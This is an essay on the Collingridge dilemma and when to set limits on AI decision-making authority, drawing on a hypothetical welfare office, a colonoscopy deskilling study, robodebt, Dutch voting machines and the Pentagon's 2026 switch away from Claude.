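# The Collingridge Dilemma and When to Fix Limits on AI Authority

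## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how does it apply to AI authority?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge's short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Writers on the regulation of new technology have cited the dilemma since the book appeared in 1980.

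The dilemma applies to AI because public offices and companies use AI systems to help with decisions about people, and a system that helps with a decision can end up making it. At some point a society has to settle which decisions AI may not make. If it does so now, it is partly guessing, but if it waits until it knows more, AI may already be making those decisions, and returning them to people may take more money and effort than anyone wants to spend.

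Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it to prevent that harm. The dilemma has two horns, the logician's term for alternatives that each end badly. The information horn, which Collingridge himself called the "prediction horn", is that early on people can change the technology but don't yet know its harms. The control horn is that by the time they know the harms, change has become slow and costly.

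### The car in 1908 and after

Collingridge used the car as an example. He argued that in 1908 people could still easily change the design of cars and the way drivers used them, but that nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil supplies or the changes in social life.

The parliamentary record from that summer mostly supports him. According to Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, the minister for local government, John Burns, told the House of Commons on 20 July that he had received sixty-nine applications from local authorities for lower speed limits. The maximum was twenty miles an hour, and councils wanted to reduce it to ten, five and in one case two. Burns had granted most of the requests, so control was easy, since a council could usually get a lower limit by applying to the minister.

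Changing the car itself was already harder. Hansard records that one MP proposed a sealed device that would cut the engine and apply the brake at the legal limit. A week later, another wanted Burns to refuse registration to any car able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Burns rejected such schemes, citing the engineering difficulties, the expense, and a Royal Commission that had examined mechanical limiters and decided against them. A Glasgow member assumed that nobody could get rid of cars entirely. Some changes were therefore difficult even in 1908, so Collingridge's picture of an early stage when change is easy is a little too simple.

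Collingridge was right about knowledge. The MPs knew that cars did harm, and complained about speed, dust and ruined road surfaces. One of them, in Hansard for 13 July, put the rise in some counties' main-road costs at as much as 60 per cent in six years and called the dust a danger to public health. These are not the harms on Collingridge's list. The Glasgow member wanted to tar all the roads to deal with the dust, which would also have made them better for cars.

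Half a century later, the harms were clear, but cars were everywhere. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how Americans changed their idea of what a street is for, and how they destroyed and rebuilt many cities to suit the car. In Britain, the official report *Traffic in Towns*, from the early 1960s, counted 6,709 road deaths in 1962, including 761 children. It forecast that there would be more than four times as many cars by 2010, and that car owners would soon be a majority of voters whose wishes would increasingly preoccupy governments. By then, anyone who wanted to restrict cars had exact figures for the deaths but had to persuade an electorate increasingly made up of car owners.

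### What Collingridge was arguing against

Wellcome Collection's *David Collingridge* describes Collingridge (1945–2005) as a technologist, but much of his work was about how people make decisions. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* places him in science and technology studies, where he was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. He wanted people who usually have no say in the direction of technology to have one.

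Collingridge opposed what he called the justificationist school, which held that a decision is rational only if whoever makes it can fully justify it. For a new technology, that usually means listing the possible outcomes, giving each a probability and a value, and choosing the option with the best expected result. Collingridge thought this hopeless. He adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's doctrine of fallibilism, which holds that people can never prove their beliefs right but make progress by finding out where they are wrong. A roulette player faces risk, because the player knows every outcome and its odds, whereas someone deciding about the car in 1908 faced ignorance, because they could not have listed the possible outcomes. Assigning probabilities to such an incomplete list only hides how much is missing.

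People who decide early will therefore make mistakes, however careful they are. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Morozov writes that Collingridge disliked the dilemma and wanted to solve it, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise stresses that he never called it insurmountable. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

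Croy found a flaw in that argument. If people were completely ignorant, they couldn't tell which mistakes would be costly, so they would have no more reason to pick the easily undone option than to choose at random. Collingridge's advice works only if people can foresee something. That seems right, and it applies to AI too. Anyone who sets a limit needs some idea of what could go wrong, though far less than a full forecast.

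### From machines to authority

AI authority is the power of an AI system to make decisions that take effect without a person having made them. A system may gain this power by law or through habit. A reserved decision is one that a rule requires a person, or a human body such as a court or committee, to make.

Imagine a welfare office that installs software to read each claimant's file and recommend whether to keep paying. In the first year, a caseworker also reads the file and makes the decision. The recommendations are usually sensible, so the caseworkers come to trust them, and the managers raise the daily load from ten files to forty. By the third year, a caseworker opens the recommendation, glances at the name and clicks "approve". In the fourth year, the managers notice that the click adds nothing and let the software send out the letters itself. They formally hand over the authority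 only then, although the software already had nearly all of it in practice by the third year. A rule that only a human may decide to stop someone's benefit would have made the fourth-year change illegal, but the third-year practice would still have looked lawful.

The program in the third year could be the same as in the first. Officials in 1908 could count cars, or in principle refuse to register them, but software can gain authority through the way people use it, with no new machine to inspect and often no signed order. The early stage can therefore end without anybody noticing. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters little for cars, because anyone can see how common they are. A minister who wants to know whether it is still early in the welfare office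 has to find out what caseworkers do just before they click.

Limiting the software's authority eases the dilemma somewhat, because it need not mean banning the software. The office can keep it as an adviser, make the decisions itself, and track how good the advice is.

But a limit is also a decision made in ignorance, so Collingridge's fallibilism applies to it as much as to the technology. Whoever draws up a list of reserved decisions is guessing which decisions will matter most and how AI will get them wrong, and may turn out to have worried about the wrong problems. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), which is mainly about quantum technology, makes a similar criticism of frameworks such as the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It argues that they are either obscure or rest on fixed categories, which presume that lawmakers can define and contain risk in advance.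 That presumption is close to the attitude Collingridge attacked. A limit can also cause harm. If the software would make fewer mistakes than an overworked caseworker, reserving the decision for the caseworker allows avoidable mistakes to continue.

### Does AI make the dilemma worse?

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because the risks are hard to forecast until people use the systems on a large scale. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, came to light only after wide deployment. Both observations concern the dilemma's information horn, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early. Discovering risks late is disastrous only if it is also difficult to act on them by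 then, which has to be argued separately.

In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (2026), Shen, a law professor in Shanghai, names four features of AI that aggravate the dilemma: developers revise systems rapidly, outsiders cannot see how the systems work, the same technology spreads across many sectors, and a weakness in one place can set off failures elsewhere. Shen argues that policy aggravates it too. States competing over AI restrict exports, screen foreign investment and subsidise their own firms in the name of national security, and this rivalry distorts what they learn from one another's rules. If Shen is right, the rivalry worsens both sides of the dilemma for AI authority. Countries learn less from, for example, a neighbour's automated welfare offices, and the fear of falling behind gives them another reason not to take authority back.

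Liebert and Schmidt argued in 2010 that the dilemma, as people usually state it, rests on three questionable assumptions: that a technology passes in order from an early stage to a late one, that the knowledge worth having is a forecast of effects, and that control comes from outside, from politicians acting on engineers. They say a good deal of modern research serves a practical purpose from the beginning, so people can examine that purpose before there are any effects to measure. Their criticism is friendly, since they doubt that anyone can eliminate the dilemma completely, and DRZE's short reading list, *Collingridge dilemma*, lists their paper as a defence of Collingridge's approach.

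Croy had also looked for a middle ground between the two sides of the dilemma. Nobody in 1990 could foresee all the effects of the electric car, but people could forecast them much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of the car. Many technologies are partly predictable in this way, and Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the severity of the tension varies from issue to issue.

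The point about purposes is strong for AI authority. When a welfare office buys software to clear files with fewer staff, everyone involved knows the purpose on the first day. People can object to a machine cutting off someone's income without first estimating how often it will be wrong. But they cannot learn from the purpose what the error rate will be or how the caseworkers will behave by the third year, and Shen's worries about opacity and speed still apply there.

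### Two kinds of entrenchment, four kinds of mistake

"Entrenchment" can mean two things here. Practical entrenchment means that people and institutions depend on a technology so much that it is hard to remove. Collingridge meant this kind when he described technologies that come to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. The welfare office reaches this point when the managers have budgeted for forty files a day and the caseworkers who could judge a file unaided have left. Legal entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, such as by writing it into a constitution or requiring a two-thirds vote to amend it.

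AI can become entrenched in practice without anyone deciding that it should, but a limit on AI becomes legally entrenched only if lawmakers choose to entrench it. They might do so because they fear practical entrenchment. They expect that in ten years the office's staff will be unable to imagine working without the software, and they want a rule that will survive the resulting pressure. But any mistakes they make in the rule will survive too. Both kinds of entrenchment can also occur together, for example if a constitution bans automated benefit decisions and the office cannot function without them.

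A limit can go wrong in its timing or in its firmness, meaning how hard it is to change or set aside. It comes too early if lawmakers fix it before they know where it should go. For example, they might reserve every benefit decision for human officials, including routine yearly renewals that the software handles well, and leave claimants waiting weeks for a signature. It comes too late if the experienced caseworkers have already gone, because parliament can still pass the rule but the office has hardly anyone left to carry it out. The limit is too firm if everyone can see the mistake about renewals but nobody has the votes to correct it, and too weak if ministers suspend it in the first busy winter.

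When to set a limit on AI authority and how hard to make it to change are separate choices. Lawmakers can set an early limit that they expect to revise, or a late one that binds their successors for decades. An early limit that is hard to change may lock in a bad guess, but one that is easy to change may be loosened just as the office comes to depend on the software, which is when the limit was meant to hold.

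A rule can also be so strict that it becomes weak in practice. *Royal conclusions*, Cunnane's magazine article on the history of British transport law, gives an example from the first years of the lorry. Some heavy vehicles had to keep to five miles an hour on certain roads, and the rule was tolerable only because the authorities rarely enforced it. If a rule required a person to make every welfare decision, an understaffed office could satisfy it on paper even under strict enforcement, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" forty times a day would be recorded as having made forty decisions.

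## How does authority given to AI become hard to take back?

Suppose that two years after the welfare office lets its software send out the letters, a new minister wants caseworkers to make the decisions again. No law prevents this and the order would be simple to write, but it would be hard to carry out because of everything else that has changed since the software arrived.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, competition narrows the choices people consider, and large scale makes mistakes slow and expensive to fix. Experts and owners also protect a favoured technology from criticism, which he called dogmatism. His examples included nuclear power stations, prefabricated tower blocks and the space shuttle. AI adds another reason, the loss of human skill. A welfare office that has relied on AI to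 decide claims may find that nobody on its staff can still judge one.

### Other systems start to rely on it

In the first year, the software only showed caseworkers a recommendation. Now the payments system reads its decisions directly, the fraud team uses its scores to choose cases, and the housing department uses them to decide who gets help with rent. A caseworker can replace the recommendation but can't produce new scores for every claimant each night for the other departments to use. A minister who wants to take back one decision therefore has to change several systems, some of which belong to other ministers.

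Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so deeply into a structure that they can't remove it without wrecking the whole. He admitted that this was close to a tautology. He also disputed the common belief that computers had arrived just in time for banks, armies and welfare agencies that were becoming too big for clerks to run. The institutions could have changed instead, he argued. Neighbourhoods might have run their own welfare, for example, with local people using their judgement. Computers allowed governments to keep welfare centralised, in a system so large that it then needed computers to run.

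When officials say they couldn't run the office without the software, they may be right about the office as it is now, but that doesn't mean there was never another way to run it. Weizenbaum also worried about big programs, written by many people over many years, that nobody understood as a whole anymore. Officials who use such a program can't predict what will break if they remove it, so they have a good reason to leave it alone even if they dislike what it does.

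### People lose the skill, or leave

The welfare office can lose the ability to judge claims simply because experienced caseworkers retire and managers don't replace them. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on delegating work to AI, Spinellis (2026) adds that employees learn by taking on harder tasks over time and may grow into roles the organisation needs later. An office that gives the simple files to software saves money now, but in ten years it may have nobody who has learned to handle the difficult ones.

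People who stay may also get worse at the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed AI software late in 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

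The researchers looked only at these unaided examinations. They compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change so that the doctors could get used to it. That gave them 795 examinations before and 648 after, by nineteen doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is very uncertain.

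Other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Including examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Doctors may have hurried because of the extra work, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to show whether they did. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the biggest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance.

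Lost skill alone does not easily explain another of their results. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they ever had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose performance it had already worsened. But the lower rate could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

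This observational study can't settle the cause because it has no comparable group of doctors who worked through the same months but never got the software. The researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in an order set by chance. In 2026 one of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies were still needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established remedy for it.

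The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, so the effect, if real, may not be a loss of skill. Attention might return within weeks of removing the software, whereas lost skill could take years to rebuild. The study ended with the software still in place, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations. For the welfare office, the retirements are probably the bigger worry, and it can count them without a clinical trial.

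### The work grows to fit the machine

Collingridge described a trap in how planners deal with uncertain demand, which he called the hedging circle. His example was energy. Planners don't know how much electricity people will want in fifteen years. They fear a shortage much more than a surplus, since everyone notices a blackout, so they forecast on the high side and build large central power stations to meet the forecast. With plenty of electricity available, consumers adjust, for instance by installing electric heating, and demand rises. The planners conclude that the forecast was right and make the next one the same way.

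No one in the circle has to be foolish, but the planners make the mistake of counting only one kind of error, a failure to supply what they forecast. By that measure, insulating houses or building many small generators always looks riskier than building another big power station, even though big power stations helped create the demand.

The same cycle can occur at the welfare office. Say it has 11,000 claimants and reviews each of them once a year. A caseworker who reviews ten files a day for 220 days gets through 2,200 a year, so five caseworkers can do the job. The managers expect claims to rise and fear a backlog, so they buy software that can handle far more files than they have. Since an extra review now costs almost nothing, the ministry starts reviewing everyone monthly, which makes 132,000 reviews a year. A minister who wants humans to make the decisions again would now need sixty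 caseworkers. She could return to yearly reviews, but by then her officials count every missed monthly review as a failure, and they will describe her plan as a cut of more than 90 per cent in checks on public money.

In 2016 the Australian government began automatically comparing tax and benefit records to find people it thought it had overpaid, a scheme that became known as robodebt. Officials had been looking into about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system raised that to about 20,000 a week. When the government abandoned the method in 2019, it gave up the extra cases rather than hire fifty times as many investigators. It could do this because nobody outside the department had wanted most of them. It would be harder for banks to take back authority from the software that decides in a moment whether each card payment looks fraudulent. They couldn't return that decision to people without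 giving up card payments as customers know them.

Scale also causes trouble when many offices depend on one system. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Software in a single office has few of these features, but a model that serves every welfare office in the country from the same data centres has most of them. A minister can then no longer try out a return to human decisions in one town first.

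### Rivals, suppliers and satisfied users

If one insurer goes back to human claims handlers while its competitors keep their software, it has higher costs and may lose customers. It might agree that all insurers should go back and still refuse to go first. Collingridge thought that competition also affects what people can imagine. Genus and Stirling explain that once everyone assumes a technology is the future, rivals compete to improve it and stop looking for alternatives. Some people who want looser European rules on automated decisions have the same worry about falling behind. Going back is harder for an army than for an insurer, and easier for a welfare office, because its claimants can't take their business to another one.

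The supplier will usually defend the system too, and may know more about it than the office does. Spinellis compares this with Boeing's 787 airliner. Boeing outsourced so much of the work that it weakened its own ability to see and fix problems, and the programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Spinellis argues that an organisation that outsources sensibly keeps enough expertise to judge the work and replace the supplier. AI adds the risk that the supplier will change the model's behaviour or price. Spinellis still thinks that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI is a moral panic.

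Collingridge distrusted experts in this position because he thought they tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that paid them. Genus and Stirling mention a case that bears on his example of the car. In the 1930s, Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. When a few people dominate a subject, their mistakes can last for decades because hardly anyone else can find them. In the welfare office, the only people who fully understand the software may be the supplier's engineers and the managers who chose it.

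But some people defend a system because it is good. A claimant who used to wait three weeks for a decision and now waits a day has a sound reason to object to the minister's plan. Resistance to removal is therefore not always entrenchment, since taking a decision back may mean losing something useful.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, takes the argument about competition much further. It starts from the observation that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, that need shrinks. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because a company replaces its staff when its rivals have done so, and a ministry does it to save money. But a strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers,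 and a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its voters. Losing economic influence can also weaken people politically, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law. In the end, people might still have the formal right to take back every decision but no way to enforce it.

One objection is that people would notice authority drifting to AI and stop it. If each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, the owner could use it to watch for the drift, and people could vote and bargain against it while they still had influence. On this view, the real danger is AI that doesn't do what its owners want, which is a different problem. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that people who see a problem can act on it. An insurer that learns of the drift from its AI adviser still can't afford to rehire its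 claims handlers if its competitors don't rehire theirs. Governments have stopped this kind of competition before, though, for example by limiting working hours for all employers at once. Kulveit and his co-authors describe what competition could do if nobody coordinated against it, and they have no example of a country where this has fully happened.

### Governments do take decisions back

Governments withdraw automated systems quite often, so not all of these mechanisms can be as strong as they sound. *Automating Public Services*, a Data Justice Lab study by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Thirty-two were in policing and law, and twelve dealt with welfare and benefit fraud.

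The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so the numbers overlap. In 31 cases the public body doubted that the system worked. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26 of the systems, journalists had investigated 24, and legal action was a factor in 19 cases. Officials' own worries about privacy, bias or fairness were a factor in only 13. Of the 31 systems that had already been in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

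Taking authority back from an automated system can be slow and painful. Redden and colleagues describe how Australia's robodebt and a similar system in Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money and left them to prove otherwise. Both systems ran for years after reviews, news reports and legal challenges had exposed the harm. In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million. The refunds were for the wrong decisions, but returning the work to people seems to have been fairly easy once ministers wanted to do it.

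These cases are weak evidence about whether a government could remove an old and useful system. Thirty of the 61 never got past a pilot. Public bodies dropped three during development and nine after a trial, and they banned or suspended eighteen in advance, mostly facial recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that police may already have tried out some of the technology in that last group. Few of the others had been running for long. Of the twelve systems or groups of systems studied in detail, the longest-lived was PredPol, crime-prediction software that the Los Angeles police gave up in 2020 after eleven years. Many of the cases were also scandals, and a scandal gives a minister a reason to act and public support that would be missing if the system worked well.

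The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and public documents, so they will also have missed systems that an office quietly switched off. Missing these creates the opposite bias, making removal look rarer than it is. Most governments keep no public register of the systems they use, so nobody knows what share are ever cancelled.

### The return to paper ballots

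A better test would be a long-established system that officials liked. Dutch voting machines come close. They weren't AI, and they had authority only to record and count votes, but by 2006 they handled about nine in ten votes in the Netherlands. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could quickly swap a machine's chips for ones that would falsify the result. They also showed that a radio receiver could pick up signals from a machine that revealed how someone was voting. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in 2008 to return to paper and red pencils.

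Germany had far less to undo, because only a small fraction of voters, about two million people, used voting machines in the 2005 federal election. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional, because ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. This objection would have applied even if the machines had counted every vote correctly. The judges let the 2005 result stand because they had no evidence of errors, and they left open the possibility of using machines that voters could check.

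The Dutch went back to paper ballots despite depending almost completely on voting machines, which suggests that the kind of dependence matters more than the amount. Almost any adult can learn to count paper ballots in an evening. Machines don't make people vote more often, so the work had not grown, and no rival country gained anything by counting faster. Elections are months or years apart, which left time to prepare. The change did slow the counts and leave municipalities with machines they could no longer use, and some kept asking for electronic voting for years. A welfare office would have none of these advantages if its experienced staff had left and its reviews had multiplied.

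### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2026 is closer to the minister's problem. The US military had used Claude to sort satellite and drone images, help identify possible targets and write software. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk. His department had six months to stop using its products.

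Within weeks, people inside the Pentagon ran into several of the mechanisms described above. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. The head of another contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. In the same week, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying it would take more than a month even to begin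 the move away from Anthropic in operations in Iran.

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, so the staff who had waited for a reprieve didn't get one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). BBC sources said that the military was still using Claude in early October, including against Iran (cited in 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The Pentagon then confirmed that it had stopped, more than a month after the deadline. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!,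 2026) notes that nobody has explained the delay.

Seven months is much faster than the contractor's estimate suggested. The order came from the top, which helped, and one official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Other companies also sold similar models, which helped even more. Scientific American reported that, within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the military's classified networks. The effect on users is harder to judge. In March they complained of lost productivity and of giving up the best tool they had. By September Michael said that the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, but he was defending his own department's decision.

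Despite the disruption, the Pentagon replaced one AI system with another. The work that went back to Excel was a stopgap, and nothing in these accounts suggests that officials planned to return Claude's tasks to people for good. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the military needed several. That follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open, but having several AI suppliers only makes it easier to switch between them. It doesn't preserve the staff and skills needed to return decisions to people. One official told Vincent about a new rule requiring members of the official's own team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

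## What can be known before AI holds the authority?

The Pentagon found out how much it depended on Claude only when it tried to stop using it. A ministry considering whether to hand decisions to AI would rather find out beforehand. How much it can learn in advance depends on the decision and on why the ministry wants to keep AI out of it.

### Where AI authority fits among technological risks

Governments have managed many technological risks quite well since Collingridge wrote. Parson explains this in *Social Control of Technological Risks* by separating how well people understand a risk from what means they have to control it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

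Parson describes three types of risk that governments have handled well. One is a new technology that causes a familiar kind of harm. For example, chemists already know what the fumes from a new factory process do, and regulators usually catch up in the end. Another is a complex system with precaution built into it, such as nuclear power or civil aviation. Nobody can list every way a reactor might fail, but a few competent organisations run the reactors, engineers add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control. Parson counts nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst. Parson notes that the expected death toll from Chernobyl, about 4,000, is well below the 13,200 deaths a year that one estimate blamed on American coal plants in 2010. He makes exceptions for nuclear waste and for the theft of material for weapons.

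The remaining success is the control of dangerous research, such as early genetic engineering in the 1970s. Scientists disagreed about whether it could cause a catastrophe, but they were a small group, mostly dependent on public money, and they paused the work while they assessed the risk. Parson admits that people may simply have been lucky.

He also describes three types that governments have handled badly. Sometimes scientists discover that a product does harm in a previously unknown way after industry has come to rely on it, as when chemists found in the 1970s that the gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Sometimes the harm depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. Drivers of more efficient cars drive further, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. And some technologies are so loosely defined that one name covers many different things. Laws based on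 the name then cover too much or too little, and researchers have easily got round clumsy bans on cloning. Parson puts AI in this last group. He warns that his types overlap and don't cover every case.

The risks of AI authority depend mainly on how people respond to it, and the technology itself is loosely defined. In the welfare office, the trouble came from what the staff and the ministry did with the program, which no engineer could have found by inspecting it. "AI" can also mean a fixed scoring formula or a language model that reads claimants' letters, and the two go wrong in different ways. Reserving a decision for officials partly avoids the problem of definition, since a rule that only an official may stop a benefit doesn't require a definition of AI. But it does require a definition of an official's decision, and it is hard to settle whether a caseworker who clicks "approve" has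 made one.

The welfare office also shares some features with the easier cases. Officials have wrongly stopped people's benefits for as long as benefits have existed, so the effects on claimants are well known. And the ministry controls what it buys, much as a research funder controls its grants.

Some of the missing knowledge already exists, but the people who need it don't have it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but thinks of this as a technical compromise with no bearing on privacy. Similarly, the caseworkers know by the third year that they no longer read the files, but the minister sees only the managers' productivity figures. Much of what looks like ignorance about AI authority would disappear if someone asked the caseworkers and believed them.

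### Bad performance and the right to decide

A government may want to reserve a decision for humans because AI makes it badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and the examiners found that the models fell short of a competent human candidate. That was a good reason not to let those models decide cases in 2025. The reason no longer applies once a model passes, and models have improved quickly since. Anyone who wants a lasting rule on this basis has to forecast how good AI will be in twenty years.

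One of the Polish judges raised a different objection, saying that AI might help with the mechanical work but must never "decide for us". Full marks in the exam would not answer this objection, because it concerns who has the right to decide. A court has legitimacy because citizens have given it the power to decide. A judge is accountable because they must give reasons and can face discipline for misconduct. And a person about to lose their home may be owed a hearing by someone who can understand what losing a home is like. These are standing-based reasons, as opposed to performance-based ones. The German judges who ruled against voting machines relied on a similar reason.

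Standing-based reasons need much less forecasting, but they still need some. The ministry has to judge whether officials will really decide or only click to approve. It could accept more mistakes for the sake of accountability, but it should first know how many. If officials wrongly stop five benefits in every hundred they review and the software wrongly stops one, keeping 10,000 reviews with officials means that 400 more people lose their income by mistake.

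A more awkward objection is that people's sense of what they are owed may change. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, point out that new technologies alter what people find acceptable. The contraceptive pill changed attitudes to sex before marriage. Machines that keep the heart and lungs of brain-dead patients working made organ donation easier and changed how doctors and patients think about the ethics of ending life. A woman who has dealt only with software since she was eighteen may find it strange that her mother's rent once depended on the mood of a stranger behind a desk. If so, a rule based on today's idea of dignity also relies on a forecast of people's values, and the dilemma's information horn applies to it after all.

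The objection works well against reasons based on mere discomfort, which often fades as people get used to something, but less well against reasons based on accountability. If nobody has to answer for a wrong decision, getting used to that changes only whether people mind. Their later approval would also be weak evidence that the arrangement is acceptable, since people often accept what they can't avoid, as Americans did with cars in their streets. But people who object to a technology before trying it may be wrong too. Standing-based reasons are therefore more lasting than performance-based ones, though not permanent, and a government can act on them with less evidence about the machines.

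### Trials, pilots, neighbours and imagined futures

Prediction comes in degrees, as Croy argued, and a government can improve its predictions a good deal without handing over any authority. The safest way is for an office to run the AI on real files but keep its answers from the officials who make the actual decisions. Researchers can do something similar for courts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave twenty model set-ups the facts of a case, the main legal issue and the arguments of two advocates in random order, and told each to rule as a court would. Such an experiment can test whether clever advocacy sways an AI judge without harming any litigant.

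But nobody acts on the stored answers, so caseworkers don't come to rely on them, claimants don't learn which phrases get favorable results, and the housing department doesn't connect its own system to them. The exercise measures the software but not how people respond to it, which is where most of the risk lies.

A limited pilot, in which AI makes real decisions for one town, shows some of those responses, such as who appeals and what the staff do with their spare time. But a pilot may still be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the software wrongly cuts off one claimant in every 2,000. A pilot with 500 reviews has about a 78 per cent chance of missing the fault. In the office that carries out 132,000 reviews a year, the same fault would wrongly cut off about 66 people a year. If every office in the country used the same software, they would all have the fault at the same time.

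Pilots are also short. Some changes may show up quickly, since the Polish endoscopists found fewer growths within months of getting their software, but a six-month pilot will end long before the experienced caseworkers retire. Dependence is very hard to test in advance because a trial is safe only while people can still do the work without the software, so it can't show what happens after they lose that ability.

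A government can learn what happens when AI holds authority from another country that gave it authority early enough. Any government can now study Australia's robodebt scheme, for example. The lessons don't fully apply elsewhere, because countries differ in their appeals, their legal aid and how many staff they still have. Scandals are also reported more widely abroad than the slow loss of an office's skill in judging claims. And if every country buys similar systems in the same few years, none will have results early enough to warn the others.

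Parson wants risk assessors to ask early how others might want to use a new capability, even when the evidence is thin. Rahwan and colleagues study that sort of question through experiments, a method they call science fiction science. They put present-day volunteers into a simulated future, change one feature of it at random and measure what the volunteers do. Between 2016 and 2018 they published studies of self-driving cars, which nobody could yet buy. As citizens, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that protected the passengers. Other experimenters found that people will obey a robot boss, and that they cooperate less with machines than with humans because they think it acceptable to exploit a machine.

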